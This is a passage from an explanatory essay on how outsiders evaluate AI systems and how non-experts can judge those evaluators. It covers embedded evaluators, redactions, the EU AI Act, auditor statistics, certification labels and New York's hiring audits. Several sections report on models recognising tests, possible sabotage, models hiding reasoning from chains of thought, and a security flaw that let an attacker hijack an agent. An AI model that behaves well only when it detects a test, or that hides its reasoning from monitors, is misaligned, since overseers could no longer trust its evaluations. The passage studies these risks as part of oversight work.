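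This was a change from earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only a document, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Redactions mattered more under the newer, deeper access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings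 depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that relied on it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details of the arrangements differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each set out that organisation's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four.

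| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Particular conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
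| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited chains of thought | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers analyse model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and also publishes some findings |

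Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

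The restriction on conversations with employees probably hinders the search for unsuspected faults the most. An evaluator can request a document only if she has some idea that it exists, but an employee who is worried about something can tell her where to look. Employees who know the company will hear about the conversation may say less.

Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which is also awkward because the case for working inside a company rests largely on risks from models it hasn't released. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with influence over the company will see those results. It will also report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

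Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government, which can demand records and penalise the bank, whereas METR works inside Anthropic with the company's agreement. METR can put pressure on Anthropic by embarrassing it with a critical report, but Anthropic still decides how to respond. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions.

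Criticism alone sometimes leads to changes. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report about AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared a revised version, which METR also reviewed.

### Government institutes and the EU AI Act

Some governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2025, OpenAI let both examine ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. By OpenAI's account, the American centre found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute,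 which could read the chain of thought of the program that monitored the agent for misuse, reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards.

Government evaluators can also use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private firms lack. But an institute that needs a company's invitation can test only what the company chooses to show it.

European law makes an assessment compulsory for high-risk systems, but usually lets the provider carry it out. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, there are three main arrangements:

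- For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and education, the provider assesses its own system.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider must use an outside organisation called a notified body unless it has fully applied recognised European standards. If it has, it can choose.
- For products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the assessment is part of the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

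So when the rules for credit scoring take effect in December 2027, the company that sells the bank its loan program will certify it alone. It must check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirm that it designed and monitors the program as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and enters the program in an EU database. The public can look up the entry but not the technical documentation.

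Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and the developer knows the system best. An outside body would also need people with the right skills, who are scarce. But the developer may overlook, or prefer not to find, the sort of fault that outsiders found in the sepsis model. The Act's main safeguard comes afterwards, when national authorities can demand the documentation and training data and, if testing doesn't settle the matter, the source code. They can also order a provider to fix a system or withdraw it from the market. They have more power than METR or Transluce, but they need a reason to look at a particular loan program among thousands of systems.

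The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require companies to give the evaluators access to their models.

### Where experts lack sound methods

Even with better access, experts don't yet know how to test for some of the faults that worry them most. The clearest example is evaluation awareness. If a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises nine out of ten of them as tests, only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%. In practice, evaluators wouldn't know which 300 to count, so they couldn't calculate even this bound with confidence.

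In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the tests were, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

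Part of METR's reason was that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but it comes from releasing the model, not from evaluating it. Evaluators also can't get this evidence for a model that only the company's staff have used. The evaluators now working inside companies are supposed to help with such models.

A model's chain of thought could reveal that the model is behaving well only because it has noticed a test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on unedited chains of thought from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But chains of thought often leave out what influenced an answer, so one that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model didn't notice it. Apollo is investigating, among other questions, whether OpenAI's models could hide such reasoning.

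Experts can also disagree about what the evidence means after they have seen all of it. METR reports that much of the redacted material on Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Although they had the documents and data and could question each other, they could not settle how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

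Comparing evaluations is also hard. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out in the EconoTimes report that evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that repeating someone else's test may require access to the model's parameters. Results also depend on the software around a model, which lets it use tools and work through long tasks. With better software, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator may therefore correctly report that a model can't do something dangerous with basic software, and a user with better software may find that it can.

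## How non-experts can judge the evaluators

When an auditing firm reports that a bank's loan program is safe to use, the loan officer and a refused applicant have to judge the auditors instead of the program. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that it need not be, because people who can't assess an expert's evidence can often find evidence about the expert. He imagines a layperson facing two experts who disagree, and lists five things she could look at:

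1. the arguments each expert gives
2. whether other experts agree
3. the experts' credentials, and what other experts think of their competence
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

### Five kinds of evidence about an evaluator

A layperson can't check most of what an expert argues, such as whether the test cases resembled the bank's customers. Goldman suggests watching how experts debate each other. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on fluency, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. Outsiders can sometimes follow a debate between AI evaluators and developers, as when METR's criticism led Anthropic to revise a risk report. But redactions can hide much of the debate, and there may be nobody to challenge an audit that a bank commissions for itself.

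Agreement among experts is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the evidence of the guru's own opinion. AI evaluators who form their own judgments can still all miss the same fault if they use the same tests or read the same documents.

A credential is also a kind of agreement, because it shows that some authority found the expert competent. It is worth more when that authority has a proven record. A medical licence has such backing, but AI auditing is a new industry. Even well-qualified experts make ordinary mistakes of judgement, and Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that they are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

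An evaluator's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well, which could account for some of the gap, but a reader who can't judge the studies still has reason to discount favourable conclusions from the ones companies sponsored.

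Anyone can ask who chose an AI evaluator, who paid it, and who could delay or redact its report. The answers won't always help to choose between evaluators, because even those who take no money from a developer may need its permission to examine its systems. Some evaluators also have an incentive to find risk, since an organisation that studies AI risk may attract more support if it finds some.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the expert was right. Similarly, if an auditor predicts that fewer than 8% of a loan program's approved borrowers will default, the bank's records will show within a few years whether that was right. A claim that an AI model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe is much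 harder to check.

### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure the applicant depends on both how often the auditor passes safe systems and how often it passes unsafe ones. Suppose 70% of systems like the bank's are safe, and an auditor passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, the auditor passes 665 of the 700 safe ones and 60 of the 300 unsafe ones, so about 92% of the 725 systems that pass are safe.

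If a second auditor also passes the system, the odds that it is safe are

$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(A\mid\text{safe})}{P(A\mid\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(B\mid A,\text{safe})}{P(B\mid A,\text{unsafe})}$$

where $A$ is the first auditor's pass and $B$ is the second's. The first two fractions are 0.7/0.3 and 0.95/0.2. If the second auditor is equally good and works independently, the last fraction is also 0.95/0.2, and the chance that the system is safe rises to about 98%. If the second auditor copies the first, the last fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 92%.

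Goldman uses a calculation of this kind to show that even partial copying can be worthless. An auditor who endorses 80% of a colleague's passes, regardless of whether the systems are safe, also adds no evidence that they are. The second auditor's endorsement is useful only if that auditor would have caught some of the first one's mistakes.

| What the applicant learns | Chance that the system is safe |
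|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% |
| One pass | 92% |
| Two independent passes | 98% |
| One pass and a copy of it | 92% |
| Two passes, where the second auditor misses 80% of the unsafe systems that the first missed | 93% |
| Two passes and one fail, all independent | 77% |
| One pass and one fail, independent | 41% |
| One pass from an auditor who passes everything | 70% |

Counting votes can be misleading. Two passes and one fail raise the chance that the system is safe only from 70% to 77%. These auditors seldom fail a safe system, so one fail is stronger evidence than one pass.

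The applicant would need to know the auditors' rates to use this, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough. If 95% of systems are safe, an auditor who passes everything without looking is right 95% of the time. The auditor in the example, who catches four out of five unsafe systems, is right only about 94% of the time because they also fail some safe systems.

Testing evaluators on planted faults could provide better figures. Researchers already hide faults in language models to test auditing tools. They could test evaluators in a similar way, by giving them a mixture of faulty and sound models and publishing how many of each the evaluators passed. The results would cover only the kinds of fault the testers thought of, but a journalist or an applicant could read them without understanding the evaluators' methods.

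### Experts with the power to punish

Few people would look up an auditor's error rates even for one program, and many programs may affect them without their knowledge. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public shouldn't have to assess AI systems one at a time. Most people are subject to AI that others have chosen, so they can't discipline a bad developer by refusing to buy, as they could with a phone maker. On this view, they can instead judge whether society has a working arrangement for controlling AI.

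Knowles and Richards base their account of that arrangement on sociological work on trust in institutions. The arrangement needs agreed signs of trustworthiness, visibly enforced rules, and people with enough power to enforce them. In practice, developers would write documentation designed for expert auditors, who would compare it with agreed measures and with earlier decisions about similar systems, much as judges use case law. An authority would then publicly remove harmful systems. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares this to food, aviation and medicines, which people seldom worry about because they trust the regulatory system to punish safety breaches.

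Explanations would still be useful to the auditors. But Knowles and Richards think explaining a system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people need to check the system themselves. Knowles expects documents written for the public to end up like terms and conditions, which hardly anyone reads. People should still be able to challenge a system in court, partly because their cases would set precedents.

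The experiments with loan decisions, data scientists and doctors support the claim that the public can't do the auditors' job. Individual explanations can still help applicants find mistakes in their own files. The theory is mainly about what makes people trust institutions, and that trust might be mistaken. A regulator could publicly punish a few companies and miss most of the others. Public penalties show that the regulator doesn't pass every system, but not how many unsafe ones it lets through.

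### Capture, conflicts of interest and democratic control

An auditor with skill and authority may still serve the companies it is supposed to examine, a problem known as capture. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions this risk and "audit washing", in which an audit makes a company look responsible without holding it to account. It also describes how auditors could select the data or models that give the most flattering results.

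Companies can get misleading results even from honest auditors. Suppose a company hires auditors one after another, each as good as the one in the example, and publishes only the first pass. An unsafe system has a 49% chance of getting a pass from at least one of three independent auditors. If the company is willing to try three, a published pass means only an 83% chance that the system is safe, down from 92%. If it is willing to try ten, the chance falls to 72%, hardly more than before any audit. Requiring companies to register every audit before it begins would help outsiders notice unpublished results.

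Democratic control would remain a problem even if all the auditors were independent. A Reuters Institute paper on journalism (2026) observes that expertise both enables and undermines democracy. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) discusses Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik's stronger claim that experts on matters of public interest have authority only if the public trusts them. They consider agreement among experts a fragile basis for authority, because bad incentives can produce a majority view. Watson answers that someone can be better placed to know the truth even if nobody believes them, as Cassandra was in Greek myth.

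Watson is right about who knows best, but public decisions also involve questions that expertise doesn't settle. In the case that prompted the dispute, a British committee declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15 because the vaccines' safety was uncertain. The government authorised them a few days later, citing wider considerations such as mental health and disruption to schools. Watson points out that the committee and the government were answering different questions, whereas the committee and its American counterpart, which did recommend vaccination, disagreed about the same question.

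An auditor might similarly find that the loan program refuses 8% of creditworthy women and 5% of creditworthy men. Measuring the difference takes expertise, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a political choice, and nobody elected the auditor to make it. Knowles and Richards deliberately leave "trustworthy" undefined and expect a shared definition to develop over time. They want the definition to reflect the public's concerns, but say little about how the public would help shape it.

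### Certification labels

A label on a product lets an auditor share its verdict with people who won't read the report. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland about uses of AI that ranged from route planning to loan approval. Labels increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also reports that labels increase adoption by increasing trust.

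In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found no such effect when people had to make a more concrete decision. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had a human adviser. The other groups had a program called FinBot, which came with either no information about its quality, a certificate from TÜV (an inspection body known in Germany for checking cars), or a mathematical proof that it followed the client's preferences.

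| Average response | No information | Certificate | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Sense of knowing how FinBot works, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Only the differences in the last row are statistically significant. The certificate and the proof may have made people feel that they understood FinBot better, although neither taught them much about how it worked. Trust changed much more when participants learned whether their investment had made or lost money. This resembles judging an adviser by their track record, but the result of a single investment is weak evidence about an adviser because it also depends on the market.

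The study may understate what a certificate can do, because participants read that it did not guarantee FinBot worked correctly. They also had some reason to be unimpressed by the proof, since a program can respect a client's preferences and still invest badly.

Labels can also mislead people. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of a seal that certified online shops' business and security practices but led shoppers to expect better products. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made people see the technology as more benevolent, a quality an audit could not establish, but it did not significantly change how they judged specific scenarios.

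None of these results shows that labels help people tell good systems from bad ones. FinBot doesn't exist, and neither do the smart fridges and voice assistants that Pfeuffer gave traffic-light labels in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, so no participant could have ended up with a better system. A more useful experiment would offer people systems of known quality, labeled by auditors with different error rates, and record whether people ignored labels from auditors who pass everything.

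People seem to care who issues a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of them in technical jobs, about labels for AI models. Their trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, though they disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. One participant compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

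The Digital Trust Council's *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification partly because the market can't tell trustworthy systems from imitations. The same problem could affect certificates, since a careless certifier can design a label that looks as good as a careful one's.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried to solve some of these problems by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

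The main result of such an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 out of 100 men and 45 out of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the New York law doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. They couldn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. One company may therefore have to audit a tool that another can use without an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

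Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Failing to publish an audit costs at most $547,500 a year in fines, and a discrimination case could cost much more. This may partly explain why nearly all the impact ratios in those first audits were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the published audits and by November 2024 had found 116 of them, in 44 reports. Someone who applied Goldman's criteria to these reports could easily have misjudged them. JetBlue and three other companies posted reports on hiring tools from the vendor HireVue. These reports probably included results from the same analyses, which the law allows, though they looked like separate evidence. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Some audits used invented applicants with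 randomly generated scores, so they provided no information about the tool.

Most audits (83%) also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for women would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under worst-case assumptions like this, which they consider unlikely. The figure would be 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

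Even a perfect audit would leave out discrimination the law doesn't cover, including by age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues that found industry lobbying helped keep the law this narrow.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law, but it didn't have enough of either thing that Knowles and Richards ask for. It could impose fines, but the law relied on complaints and gave it no power to investigate without one. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

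The department reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Applicants could hardly have discovered this, but outside experts could, because the law had made the audits public and the comptroller could examine the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes should help the department catch more violations, but the law will still give employers wide discretion over whether it applies to them and allow them to use a tool whatever its impact ratio.
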